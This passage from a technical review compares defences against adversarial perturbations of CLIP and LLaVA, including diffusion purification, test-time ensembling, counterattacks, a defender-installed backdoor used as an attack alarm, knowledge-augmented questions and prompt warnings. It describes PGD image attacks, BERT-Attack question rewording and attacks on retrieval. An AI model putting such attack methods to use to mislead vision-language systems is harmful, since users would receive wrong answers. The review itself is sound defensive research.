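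Cleaning that takes much less compute also works against weak attacks. JPEG-DL, a trainable form of JPEG compression, recovered 92% of LLaVA's COCO score at 2/255 and 66% at 4/255. Perturbations made for the undefended model evidently lose much of their effect after modest changes to the image. At 16/255, the score was only 5.0 with JPEG-DL, compared with 100.0 with DiffPure and 109.7 with DiffCAP.

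CLIPure fails at captions for a simpler reason. It corrects only the vector of the classification token, whereas LLaVA's language model works from the features of the image patches, which keep the full perturbation. When CLIP classifies images, that single vector is all it uses, and CLIPure does well:

| Defence | Caltech101 (clean / 2/255 / 4/255) | ImageNet-R (clean / 2/255 / 4/255) |
|---|---|---|
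| None | 83.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 87.9 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| FARE-4 | 84.7 / 76.7 / 64.1 | 80.2 / 61.6 / 40.6 |
| DiffPure | 83.6 / 83.2 / 83.1 | 81.0 / 79.7 / 79.7 |
| CLIPure | 82.9 / 80.8 / 80.1 | 87.7 / 85.4 / 84.6 |
| DiffCAP | 82.6 / 81.7 / 80.9 | 87.2 / 84.4 / 81.1 |

ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. DiffPure loses seven points on the dataset's clean images, possibly because heavy denoising makes a drawing look more like a photograph.

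### Averaging over transformed copies

Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) averages CLIP's predictions over several transformed copies of the image, for example the mirror image, four crops and the mirror images of those crops. It needs no generative model. Shifting or flipping the image weakens a perturbation fitted to exact pixel positions.

R-TPT also uses many transformed copies of each test image, 64 in the tests by Su and Balogh. For each image, it adjusts the text prompt with a gradient step that makes the predictions on individual copies more confident. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to copies whose vectors are close to those of other copies. Su and Balogh point out that this can fail when the perturbation survives the transformations, because the misclassified copies may also be confident and close together.

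Averaging can raise accuracy even without an attack. In tests reported by *Backdoor as Probe* with the large ViT-L/14 encoder, TTE raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.2% on Caltech101 and from 68.1% to 71.5% on ImageNet. A likely reason is that some of CLIP's errors depend on framing, and different copies make different errors. Let m be the average lead of the right class over its best rival, s the standard deviation of that lead from copy to copy, and ρ the correlation between copies. The average over n copies has the same mean m, but its standard deviation is only

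$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Suppose the leads are normally distributed with mean m = 0.01 and standard deviation s = 0.02. CLIP then classifies a single copy correctly 69% of the time. Averaging nine independent copies would raise this to 93%, but copies of one photograph are correlated, and with ρ = 0.8 the figure is 71%. If m is −0.01, averaging the same correlated copies lowers the chance of a right answer from 31% to 29%. Averaging therefore raises clean accuracy only where CLIP is right on more than half of the copies, and only if the copies still show the details needed to identify the class. On EuroSAT's satellite images, TTE lowered clean accuracy from 54.8% to 41.1%.

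Averaging alone is a weak repair because it cancels errors that differ between copies of the image, while a strong perturbation pushes most copies in the same wrong direction. In Su and Balogh's tests with perturbations of size 4/255, TTE averaged only 8.6% accuracy on attacked images across 13 datasets, and R-TPT averaged 33.1%.

### Moving the vector away from the attack

The test-time counterattack (TTC), introduced in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, turns the attacker's own tool against the perturbation. With φ for the image encoder, it runs PGD to find a second small perturbation that solves

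$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_c} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2$$

The idea is that the attack has trapped the vector in a small region of wrong answers, so a push in almost any direction may free it. However, the objective does not favour the right class. Su and Balogh measured an average accuracy of 19.7% for TTC at 4/255, and Malik and colleagues measured 23.3% on 12 largely overlapping datasets, which are recovered shares of 31% and 35%.

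ATAC, Su and Balogh's own method, estimates a direction for the push. It encodes the image, its mirror image and four slightly rotated copies. The transformations weaken the attack, so the vectors of the copies should lie somewhat closer to where the clean image would be. ATAC computes the shift to each copy, the average shift, and how well the individual shifts agree:

$$d_i = \phi(x_i) - \phi(x), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i, \bar d)$$

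In a clean image the shifts scatter, and in an attacked one they tend to point the same way. If c exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces φ(x) with φ(x) + 7d̄, far beyond the copies. (The formula in the paper has the subtraction the other way round, which would push the vector away from the copies. That can hardly be the intention.)

ATAC's results look too good. At 4/255, it raises average accuracy on attacked images from 0.1% to 80.9%, while the original CLIP scores only 62.6% on clean images. That is a recovered share of 129%. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, CLIP is right for 15.3% of clean images, and ATAC is right for 65.6% of attacked ones.

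Su and Balogh trace this to the attack. Ordinary PGD uses the correct label and moves the vector directly away from it, so the reverse direction points to the correct label, even for images that CLIP originally misclassified. They tested the explanation on six datasets, where CLIP's clean accuracy averages 60.8%. The recovered shares are calculated from their averages.

| Attack | CLIP | With ATAC | Recovered share |
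|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% | 134% |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% | 146% |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong label | 0.0% | 54.1% | 89% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 0.2% | 35.4% | 58% |
| PGD without labels | 10.0% | 37.5% | 54% |

An attacker who stops early therefore does much better against ATAC than one who pushes as far as the budget allows. The lower rows better show how much of CLIP's own ability ATAC restores. The leak may also raise the scores of other repairs tested against ordinary PGD.

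### Adjusting the correction to the image

ReACT-CLIP, which Malik and colleagues released in August 2026, corrects the vector with random noise instead of rotations. Its starting point is that weak and strong attacks need different amounts of correction. To estimate the amount, it adds weak noise (0.02) and stronger noise (0.05) to the image, measures how far the vector moves each time, and computes

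$$r = \frac{d_{high} - d_{low}}{d_{low}}, \qquad \sigma = 0.03 + 0.042\,r$$

It then makes ten copies with noise of standard deviation σ and averages their vectors into an anchor. It moves the original vector through the anchor to twice the anchor's distance from the starting point. The two constants come from Caltech256 images attacked at four budgets.

A separate rule determines whether to correct an image. It adds r to a measure of how much CLIP's class probabilities change under a mild transformation, and corrects the image only if the sum reaches 0.7. With r alone, 74.2% of the clean images that CLIP classified correctly were left unchanged. Adding the second measure raised this to 95.4%.

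The table gives average accuracy in percent over 12 datasets, under 10-step PGD computed against the undefended CLIP. AOM, an earlier method, applies a correction of fixed strength to every image.

| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
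| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

ReACT-CLIP recovers 87% of the lost accuracy at a budget of 1/255 and 90% to 92% at the larger budgets, but lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.1 points. Malik and colleagues attacked only images that CLIP had classified correctly, so the attack cannot reveal the labels of images that CLIP got wrong. This limits the kind of leak that inflates ATAC's scores.

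The flat row is still a reason to doubt the strength of the attack. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can also use a perturbation of 1/255, so accuracy under the strongest attack can't be higher at the larger budget. But in a test with 100 PGD steps on nine datasets, ReACT-CLIP scored 59.0% at 1/255 and 64.3% at 16/255, so the attacks at the larger budgets were not the strongest available. They pushed the vector further in a direction that made them easier to detect and reverse. ATAC likewise did best against the largest perturbations.

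### A backdoor as an alarm

*Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026) proposes BaP, which installs a backdoor in CLIP to detect attacks. The defender chooses the backdoor's trigger, which is the typical change that an attack causes in the encoder's activations.

To find that change, the defender attacks 1,000 ImageNet photographs with PGD at 1/255 and averages the difference between attacked and clean activations at layer 6. BaP keeps only the part of this difference that lies in directions where clean images have little activity. Call the result t, and let y be an output direction that clean images also rarely use. BaP then edits one weight matrix:

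$$W' = W + \frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|_2^2}$$

For an activation h, the edit adds the output y(t·h)/‖t‖², which is large only if h contains much of the typical attack shift. BaP flags an image when the response along y reaches 1.93, a threshold that 5% of the clean calibration images exceed. The output direction starts from an arbitrary phrase, "a white teapot", and other phrases work equally well.

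BaP then alters each flagged image in three small steps. The first two push the image's vector away from its current position, as TTC does, and the third pulls its activations towards those of clean images. On 16 datasets with the mid-sized ViT-B/16 encoder, accuracy on attacked images averaged 52.3% with all three steps and 22.3% without the push. TTC, which has the push but no pull, scored 24.5% in the same tests.

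The comparison below uses the larger ViT-L/14 encoder. The attack is 10-step PGD with a small budget of 1/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | TTE | TTC | R-TPT | BaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.1 / 0.6 | 71.5 / 32.4 | 54.7 / 35.8 | 71.2 / 60.0 | 65.9 / 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4 / 1.1 | 92.3 / 47.0 | 94.1 / 18.4 | 90.2 / 82.1 | 93.2 / 53.7 |
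| Caltech101 | 85.3 / 5.0 | 91.2 / 73.5 | 81.6 / 41.6 | 89.0 / 81.6 | 84.2 / 65.7 |
| StanfordCars | 73.0 / 0.2 | 73.4 / 21.4 | 61.9 / 30.3 | 77.5 / 59.8 | 71.8 / 63.3 |
| FGVCAircraft | 28.1 / 0.0 | 30.2 / 5.3 | 23.4 / 12.1 | 33.2 / 20.7 | 26.5 / 29.2 |
| EuroSAT | 54.8 / 0.1 | 41.1 / 12.0 | 52.1 / 7.7 | 38.8 / 33.6 | 52.3 / 24.8 |
| Average of 16 | 68.9 / 1.7 | 69.6 / 37.4 | 62.6 / 28.7 | 68.9 / 60.4 | 67.5 / 54.9 |

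On average, R-TPT recovers 87% of the lost accuracy, BaP 79%, TTE 53% and TTC 40%. On aircraft images, BaP scores higher under attack than on clean inputs, which may be another case of the attack leaking the label.

No method is best on every dataset, probably because each relies on a regularity that holds only for some images. R-TPT needs copies of the image that still show the object. This works for photographs of everyday things, but R-TPT loses 16 points on clean satellite images. BaP's attack detector and its estimate of normal activations both come from ImageNet. CIFAR-10's tiny images look blurred when enlarged to CLIP's input size, and they may produce different activations. A plain low-pass filter did better than BaP on CIFAR-10, with 71.0% accuracy under attack and 94.3% on clean images, because the enlarged images have little fine detail to lose.

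The ranking also changes with the encoder and the attack budget. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, R-TPT keeps 51.0% accuracy under attack and BaP keeps 39.6%. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller ViT-B/32, BaP leads by 63.1% to 35.1%, the reverse of the result in the table. At a larger budget of 4/255, with ViT-B/16 and the targeted form of AutoAttack's improved PGD, BaP leads on general objects (35.3% against 28.4%), but R-TPT leads on fine-grained classes such as flowers and cars (42.8% against 17.4%).

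BaP has also done little for generated text so far. Against two attacks on LLaVA's captions at 16/255, it raised a similarity score from 21.1 to 24.6 and from 19.1 to 23.6, where 100 is the score of the caption for the clean image without the defense. BaP therefore recovered 4% and 6% of the similarity lost to the attacks.

### Running times

The table lists milliseconds per image measured by three groups, each using its own hardware. Fu and colleagues timed only the added purification, while the others timed the whole classification.

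| Method | Fu and colleagues | *Backdoor as Probe* | Su and Balogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| TTE | – | 5.4 | – |
| CLIPure | 10 | – | – |
| ATAC | – | – | 18.4 |
| BaP | – | 30.6 | – |
| TTC | – | 34.2 | 20.7 |
| R-TPT | – | 176 | 916 |
| DiffCAP | 1,100 | – | – |
| DiffPure | 2,300 | – | – |

The two measurements for R-TPT differ by a factor of five, so only large differences between methods are informative. Diffusion takes hundreds of times as long as a CLIP classification. An added second may be acceptable when LLaVA writes a long answer, but not when CLIP classifies millions of images. Retrained encoders such as FARE add no time after training.

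BaP's average time per image depends on the share of images that have been attacked. It takes 3.75 milliseconds for a clean image that it doesn't alter and 57.4 for an attacked one, and the average in the table assumes equal numbers of each. If one image in a hundred is attacked, the average is about 4.3 milliseconds, about 40 times faster than R-TPT. ReACT-CLIP can also save time on images it doesn't correct, because it needs four encodings to decide whether to correct an image and another ten only to make the correction.

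## Experiments that add knowledge or text to the question

A VLM's answer depends on the question as well as the image, so a developer can also try to repair it by changing the text. Some methods add outside facts to the question, which should help most when an attacker has swapped one of its words. These facts can clarify an unfamiliar word, but they don't describe what a particular photograph shows. Other methods reword the question or put a warning before it, in the hope that a perturbed image will lose its effect when the words around it change.

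### Generated knowledge for reworded questions

Yeh and colleagues designed their repair for VQA-NLE models, which can fail when a question changes by a single word. In one of their examples, the image shows a woman skiing downhill. Asked why she is wearing goggles, the model answers that they protect her eyes. When "wearing" is changed to "using", it answers "to photograph because the woman is using a camera." Yeh and colleagues infer that the model associates certain words with certain answers, and that a short statement about the question's main concept would help it treat synonyms alike.

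BERT-Attack produces the attacked questions, subject to the similarity limit of 0.8. It ranks the candidate questions by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the wording a high probability. This favours questions that read naturally.

The repair has four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the question, along with instructions and a few worked examples, and writes a short statement about the question's main concept.
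2. The system appends the statement to the question after the words "based on the fact that".
3. DistilGPT2, the small language model in these systems, processes the image, the question and the statement as one sequence and writes the answer and explanation.
4. Yeh and colleagues fine-tune DistilGPT2 on these longer inputs, separately for each dataset.

The combined input is

$$Z = (Z^I_1, \dots, Z^I_x,\; Z^Q_1, \dots, Z^Q_m,\; Z^K_1, \dots, Z^K_r)$$

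with one vector for each of the x image patches, m question tokens and r knowledge tokens. The patch vectors come from CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder. For fine-tuning, Yeh and colleagues used the training sets of VQA-X (29,000 question-answer pairs with human explanations) and A-OKVQA (17,100, with questions that often require general knowledge).

### The knowledge comes from the original question

For the costume photograph, the attack replaced "event" in the question with "invitational". The repaired model received the attacked question together with a statement that begins "Events are organized gatherings of people", and it answered yes, "There are people dressed up."

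That statement defines "event", a word that no longer appears in the question, so GPT-4o almost certainly wrote it from the original question. Yeh and colleagues describe the same procedure for another case in their limitations section, where a statement about dresses, taken from "Does the dress have sleeves?", helps with "Does the gown have sleeves?"

A real defender receives only the attacked question, and anyone who had the original could ask that instead. If GPT-4o saw only "Is this at an invitational?", it would more likely explain that an invitational is a competition for invited participants, and the model might then answer no for a better reason. Not having the original would probably matter less for the gown question, because a statement about gowns would also mention sleeves. The original is therefore most important when the attack has changed the question's meaning.

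In a second example, the attack changed "Is this room clean?" to "Is this room neat?", and the model still answered yes but gave the irrelevant reason that "there is a toilet and a sink." GPT-4o's statement defined cleanliness as the absence of "dirt, dust, or clutter", and the repaired model explained that "there is no dirt or clutter on the floor." This explanation is better, but the model could have copied it from the statement without using the picture. Asking the same question about a dirty room, with the same statement attached, would show whether it did.

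Even a statement that GPT-4o writes from the original question can be useless. For one question about a dress, it wrote about the dress photograph that became famous in 2015 because people disagreed about the colours.

### Whether the repair restores accuracy

Yeh and colleagues write that the added knowledge "not only restores but also improves" the reliability of explanations. Their text-attack experiments compare questions with one noun made plural, questions rewritten by BERT-Attack, and rewritten questions with knowledge added. They do not include the original model's results on the original questions. Without that baseline (A0), readers cannot calculate the recovered share, and a rise over the attacked score does not show that performance returned to its earlier level.

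The attack's reported effect has the same problem, because it is measured against the plural-noun questions, which are themselves altered. Relative to those questions, BERT-Attack lowered BLEU-2, a measure of two-word sequences shared with the human explanation, by 4% on VQA-X, and lowered METEOR, a related measure, by 1.9% on A-OKVQA.

The return of accuracy "to its original level" can't replace the missing result, because Yeh and colleagues used it to decide when to stop fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model also had help from GPT-4o on every question, and its accuracy without that help could be lower than the original model's.

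The repaired model has both an added statement and extra training that the attacked model lacks, so comparing the two models does not separate these effects. A developer could do so by fine-tuning one copy for the same number of steps without knowledge and another with statements that belong to other questions. If either copy did as well under attack as the repaired model, the content of the knowledge would not be the cause. Generating the statements from attacked questions would show how much of the benefit remains in realistic use.

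Yeh and colleagues tested the repair only on reworded questions, not on their image attack, which erases objects. They also tested it only with DistilGPT2. A larger language model may already treat "gown" and "dress" alike and gain less from the statements. Since GPT-4o can process images, a developer who calls it for every question could also send it the image.

### Facts from a database in text-only models

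An earlier repair of this kind, in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023), has better controls, although it involves no images. It addresses contradictions between a model's explanations of its own answers. *Make Up Your Mind!* (2019) defines two explanations as inconsistent if they give contradictory arguments about the cases they are meant to explain. For example, a model might describe a traffic light as red in reply to one question and as green in reply to another about the same scene. In the 2023 paper, Jang, Majumder and colleagues built a faster attack to find such contradictions and then tried to reduce them with outside facts.

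The attack keeps one part of the input fixed and changes the rest. It creates statements that contradict the model's explanation by adding or removing "not", replacing an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or replacing the last noun with an unrelated one. For each contradictory statement, a second network, trained to generate inputs from explanations, writes an input that might lead the model to produce it. The attack succeeds if the model then produces one of the contradictory statements.

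In one case, the fixed text describes a man riding a dirt bike through the desert air. For the claim "A man is on a motorbike", the model WT5 generated the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike, but for "The man is riding a motorbike", it generated the explanation that a dirt bike is not a motorbike.

To repair this, Jang and colleagues look up the things named in the fixed text in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. For each thing, they choose the fact with the highest score

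$$s_j = w_j \cdot \frac{N}{N_{r_j}}$$

where $w_j$ is ConceptNet's own weight for the fact, N is the number of facts found, and $N_{r_j}$ is the number that express the same type of relation. The score favours rarer relations, so a long list of similar facts does not crowd out the others. They turn each chosen fact into a short sentence and append it to the input. With the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, WT5 gave the same explanation for both claims.

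A real defender would also have the fixed text, because the attack doesn't change it. Jang and colleagues also ran the attack against the repaired models, so the results do not depend on reusing old examples. They tested on e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and on Cos-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each cell gives the result without and then with added facts. The last column gives the average human rating, from 0 to 1, of whether the explanation justifies the answer.

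| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Cases with a contradiction | Explanation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 90.7% / 90.9% | 3.13% / 2.42% | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| WT5, e-SNLI | 90.6% / 90.9% | 12.88% / 11.45% | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| CAGE, Cos-E | 61.4% / 62.6% | 0.42% / 0.11% | 0.43 / 0.44 |
| WT5, Cos-E | 65.1% / 65.5% | 0.95% / 0.84% | 0.55 / 0.56 |

Contradictions became rarer in every row, and accuracy did not fall. But the benefit is smaller than the paper's headline figure suggests. The repaired models withstood the attack on 58% of the examples where the original models had failed, and about a fifth of the repaired models' contradictions were new. Given these two figures, the total should have fallen by nearly half, but it fell by only 11% to 23% in three of the four rows. It fell by 74% for CAGE, but the Cos-E rates are based on very few cases. The attack found only 13 contradictory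 explanations for the original WT5 on Cos-E.

Jang and colleagues checked whether the repair worked only because the attack also draws on ConceptNet. The attack reused 0.3% of the facts supplied to the repaired models on e-SNLI and none on Cos-E, so this overlap explains little. It is less clear how the facts help. One of those added to the dirt-bike example, that air has oxygen, is irrelevant. In another case, a model stopped contradicting itself about dogs and birds after receiving the fact that a dog is distinct from a cat. Jang and colleagues suggest that it inferred a difference between dogs and other animals. Any extra sentence may also have changed the output enough to remove the contradiction, and a test with random facts could distinguish these explanations.

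### Asking many questions about one image

Text can also be a repair for an attacked image. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, propose a method that adds no outside facts and needs no training. It works with any VLM that accepts questions, including commercial models whose weights are secret:

1. A language model (GPT-4.1-mini in the main tests) rewrites the question in five ways.
2. It breaks each version into three simple questions about single visual facts, such as whether an object is present or what colour it is.
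3. The VLM answers all 15 questions about the attacked image.
4. The language model combines each set of three answers into one, and the five resulting answers go to a majority vote.

The language model writes the questions without access to the image, so the perturbation can't influence them. For captions, the method uses two rewordings with five simple questions each, and the language model composes a caption from the answers.

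Xu and colleagues describe this as a textual relative of randomized smoothing, but the smoothing theorem does not apply. The theorem covers noise added to the same input that the attacker changes, whereas this defence varies the question while the attacker changes the image. Voting over questions therefore gives no guarantee about the size of perturbation the defence can withstand.

The table gives results for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 under PGD at 2/255. ImageNet-D contains computer-generated pictures of familiar objects with unusual backgrounds and other details. The caption score is CLIPScore, a similarity computed with CLIP, multiplied here by 100. Each middle column gives the clean score and then the attacked score, and the recovered shares are calculated from these scores.

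| Model and task | No defence | FARE | PDA | Recovered share, FARE | Recovered share, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, VQA-v2 questions | 86.2 / 44.5 | 82.8 / 70.3 | 87.1 / 75.4 | 62% | 74% |
| 7B, ImageNet-D | 62.5 / 24.8 | 64.0 / 51.1 | 75.8 / 57.0 | 70% | 85% |
| 7B, COCO captions | 85.8 / 75.3 | 83.5 / 80.6 | 86.0 / 77.4 | 50% | 20% |
| 13B, VQA-v2 questions | 88.6 / 59.3 | 83.8 / 72.9 | 87.9 / 78.7 | 46% | 66% |
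| 13B, ImageNet-D | 64.6 / 32.0 | 69.5 / 62.5 | 79.8 / 56.6 | 94% | 75% |
| 13B, COCO captions | 86.5 / 75.7 | 83.3 / 80.5 | 86.2 / 77.8 | 44% | 19% |

PDA performs well on question answering and barely reduces clean accuracy, but it recovers only about a fifth of the lost caption score. A caption has to mention whatever matters in the picture, and the language model generates its questions without access to the picture, so they may miss it.

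On ImageNet-D, the recovered share overstates how well PDA counteracts the perturbation, because asking more questions also improves answers about clean images. With the 13B model, clean accuracy rises by 15.2 points. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy shrinks from 32.6 points to 23.2, so more than two thirds of the attack's effect remains. The VQA-v2 results with the same model are much better evidence that PDA counteracts the perturbation, because the gap shrinks from 29.3 points to 9.2 while clean accuracy barely changes.

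Voting alone cannot explain the gain. If five independent answers to a two-way question were each right 44.5% of the time, the majority would be right only about 40% of the time. The new questions must therefore escape the attack individually. Xu and colleagues' tests of an older method, SemanticSmooth, support this. Its voting over ten ordinary paraphrases raised the 7B model's accuracy under attack on VQA-v2 only from 44.5% to 45.2%.

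A version of PDA that uses less compute changes the answer options as well as the question's wording, so that a choice between "jeans" and "t shirt" becomes a choice between "lower body wear" and "upper body wear". The VLM answers five such questions, and a majority vote decides the final answer. On ImageNet-D, this raised the attacked accuracy of the 7B model from 26.8% to 57.0%, about as much as the full method did. A perturbation that pushes the model towards the word "jeans" may have less influence on a choice between other words.

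In tests with the 13B model, the faster version took 5.5 seconds per image, compared with 4.5 for LLaVA alone and 15.5 for the full method. It recovered much less accuracy on VQA-v2 than the full method did, going from 47.2% to 58.4%. Xu and colleagues also tried three, five, seven and nine paraphrases in two other reduced versions. Accuracy had mostly stopped rising by five, so adding more doesn't appear to help.

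### How much PDA depends on the attack and on its helper

The attack in these tests is fairly weak. Undefended LLaVA still answered 42% of the VQA-v2 questions correctly at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255, whereas the stronger attacks of Schlarmann and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0.0% at 4/255. The two tests used different questions, as the clean scores show, but repair is easier after an attack that leaves so many answers correct. In the main tests, Xu and colleagues also fitted each perturbation to a single version of the question. Their attacks on the whole procedure belong with the tests of informed attackers.

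Random augmentation, which makes small random changes to the image, worked nearly as well as PDA against the same perturbations. It raised accuracy under attack to 70% on VQA-v2 and 55% on ImageNet-D, compared with 75% and 57% for PDA. Together, the two methods reached 80% and 67%, so they can complement each other. The results also suggest that these perturbations are easily disrupted.

PDA also depends on the language model that assists it. Xu and colleagues tested four helpers with four VLMs on attacked VQA-v2 images. Ovis2 scored 88.0% without a defence, 89.8% with GPT-4.1-mini as the helper, and 61.2% with the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. InternVL3 fell from 69.6% to 58.4% with Llama. All four VLMs scored between 58% and 61% with Llama, although their undefended scores ranged from 47.2% to 88.0%, so many of the answers probably come from the helper rather than the VLM. Running the helper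 without any VLM answers would measure how accurately it can guess.

Xu and colleagues also submitted images attacked on LLaVA to commercial models. With PDA, accuracy on VQA-v2 rose from 81% to 90% for GPT-5, from 82% to 88% for Claude and from 76% to 86% for Gemini. They give no clean scores for these models, so the gains may reflect better question answering in general. The same caution applies to LLaVA under weaker attacks, because these did little damage. When they computed perturbations on a separate image encoder, undefended LLaVA kept 58% accuracy on ImageNet-D, close to its clean score of 62.5%.

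### Warning the model about the image

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, tried a much simpler method. They added a sentence before LLaVA's usual caption request, saying that the image was or could be adversarially perturbed. For comparison, they tried a sentence about clouds over an ancient city and a string of 50 random characters.

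They attacked 1,000 COCO photographs at 8/255 with 100 steps of the improved PGD from AutoAttack. The table gives CIDEr scores for clean images first, then for attacked images.

| Text before the request | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 119.0 / 12.5 | 123.7 / 7.0 |
| The image is perturbed | 64.1 / 54.1 | 122.1 / 114.7 |
| The image could be perturbed | 112.8 / 91.5 | 125.3 / 113.5 |
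| Random characters | 120.9 / 94.6 | 120.5 / 111.7 |
| Sentence about clouds | 108.0 / 88.5 | 120.7 / 111.1 |

The milder warning recovers 74% of the lost score with the 7B model and 91% with the 13B model. Random characters recover 77% and 90%, so the meaning of the warning contributes little. A definite warning cuts the smaller model's clean score almost in half.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models attend more to their inputs when the inputs are hard to relate to each other. A simpler explanation is that the attacker optimized each perturbation for one exact request. The perturbation steers the language model through a particular sequence of words, and any extra text changes how the model processes the image features. If so, the features must still contain much of what the picture shows, because otherwise no wording could restore a good caption. An attack aimed only at the image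 encoder would not depend on the request, so extra text would probably do little against it.

For question answering, Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a separate language model, based on Mistral 7B, rewrite each VQAv2 question before LLaVA received it. In two conditions, they told the rewriting model that the image was or could be perturbed, but the rewritten question did not necessarily mention this. Under the same attack, the accuracy of the 7B LLaVA model rose from 26.7% to 48.8% with plain rephrasing and to 50.7% and 50.0% with the two warnings, while clean accuracy stayed within two points of the original 70.0%. Most of the benefit again came from the different wording. Longer questions written without a warning did worse than the other rewrites, at 42.2% under attack and 57.1% on clean images.

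With the 13B model, mentioning a possible perturbation gave 63.2%, compared with 54.8% for plain rephrasing. This is the strongest support for the warning itself, but a single difference is weak evidence, especially since the paper's appendix lists several identical scores for the two model sizes at other budgets, which looks like a copying error.

The results of Bhagwatkar and colleagues are hard to reconcile with those of Xu and colleagues, who found that ordinary paraphrases barely helped LLaVA on VQA-v2. An attack may do two kinds of damage, one tied to the exact wording of the question and the other to the image features, and rephrasing would remove only the first kind. Rephrasing brought LLaVA 7B to 48.8% in one study and 45.2% in the other, so the main difference may be that the attack in the first study relied more on the wording. This is a guess, because the two studies used different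 budgets and questions.

### Retrieved knowledge under image attack

None of these experiments looks up facts about the particular image, although retrieval is a common way to give VLMs information they lack. Few studies appear to have tested retrieval as a defence against perturbed images. In their January 2026 survey, Fu and Zhang divide VLM defences into training-time methods, test-time adaptation and training-free changes to the input or its features, with no category for outside knowledge.

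Attacks can also target retrieval. *HV-Attack* (2025) perturbs images to mislead systems that retrieve passages before a VLM answers. It tests the attack on 5,046 questions from OK-VQA, which require outside knowledge, and 1,000 from InfoSeek, with a database of two million image-text pairs. It measures whether the five retrieved passages contain the answer and whether the VLM gives it.

A system must identify what is in the picture before it can find relevant facts. If it searches with the image's vector and a perturbation has made a husky resemble a wolf, the search will return passages about wolves, and the VLM will receive misleading text along with the distorted image. Searching with the question alone avoids the perturbation, but for "What breed is this dog?" it returns descriptions of many breeds, and the VLM still has to choose among them using the attacked image.

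## Measurements of whether explanations recover along with answers

A repair can restore a model's answer without restoring the reason given for it, so researchers need to score explanations separately. They could measure at least three properties: whether an explanation resembles what a person wrote about the same image, whether it agrees with the image, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it names what led the model to its answer.

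An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a model might say that a photograph isn't old "because the man is wearing modern clothes", the same reason a human annotator gave. If an attacker erases the man and the model repeats the sentence, the explanation still matches the human one but no longer agrees with the image. Even with the man in the picture, the explanation is unfaithful if the model gave that answer only because the photograph is in colour. Changing the clothes and the colours separately would show which of them affects the answer.

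### Scores that compare an explanation with a human one

Resemblance to human explanations is the easiest property to measure, because datasets such as VQA-X already contain explanations written by people. BLEU counts how many of the model's words and short word sequences also occur in the human text, and penalises output that is too short. METEOR matches single words, including synonyms and words with different endings, and gives more weight to covering the human text. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

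None of these scores uses the image, and a small difference in wording can reverse the meaning. If the human wrote "the room has no dirt on the floor" and the model writes "the room has dirt on the floor", the two share seven words in order, and ROUGE-L is 0.93 out of 1. "Everything looks tidy" is closer in meaning to the human's sentence but would score 0 because it shares no words with it.

BERTScore, from *BERTScore* (2019), compares meanings more flexibly. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. Each word of the explanation, with vector $\hat{x}_j$, is then matched to the most similar word of the human text, with vector $x_i$, and the other way round:

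$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i \cos(\hat{x}_j, x_i), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(\hat{x}_j, x_i), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here m and n are the lengths of the two texts. "Tidy" now raises the score because it is close to "clean". But unrelated English sentences also share many similar words, so scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), one model's METEOR score on a dataset of image explanations was only 44% of a rival's, but its BERTScore was 92% of the rival's.

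All of these scores agree only weakly with human ratings. *e-ViL* (2021) compared them on 3,566 generated explanations. BERTScore and METEOR did best, but their highest rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.293. On VCR, a dataset with more speculative explanations, BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr had no significant correlation with the ratings. The scores work somewhat better for captions, where *VCRScore* (2025) found correlations of 0.17 to 0.22 for BLEU and 0.38 to 0.47 for METEOR and BERTScore.

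Human-written explanations are also an imperfect standard. According to the survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), those in several datasets omit part of what is needed to justify the answer. The survey recommends that every study of written explanations include some human evaluation, even on a small sample.

A language model that accepts images can also judge explanations by checking them against the picture. *From Vision To Language through Graph of Events in Space and Time* (2025) used several commercial models to rank descriptions of videos, alongside human rankings and the usual text scores. In a test of a repair, the judge should receive the clean picture, because the attacked one could mislead it too. The judge still can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, because neither the picture nor the explanation shows how the tested model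 reached its answer.

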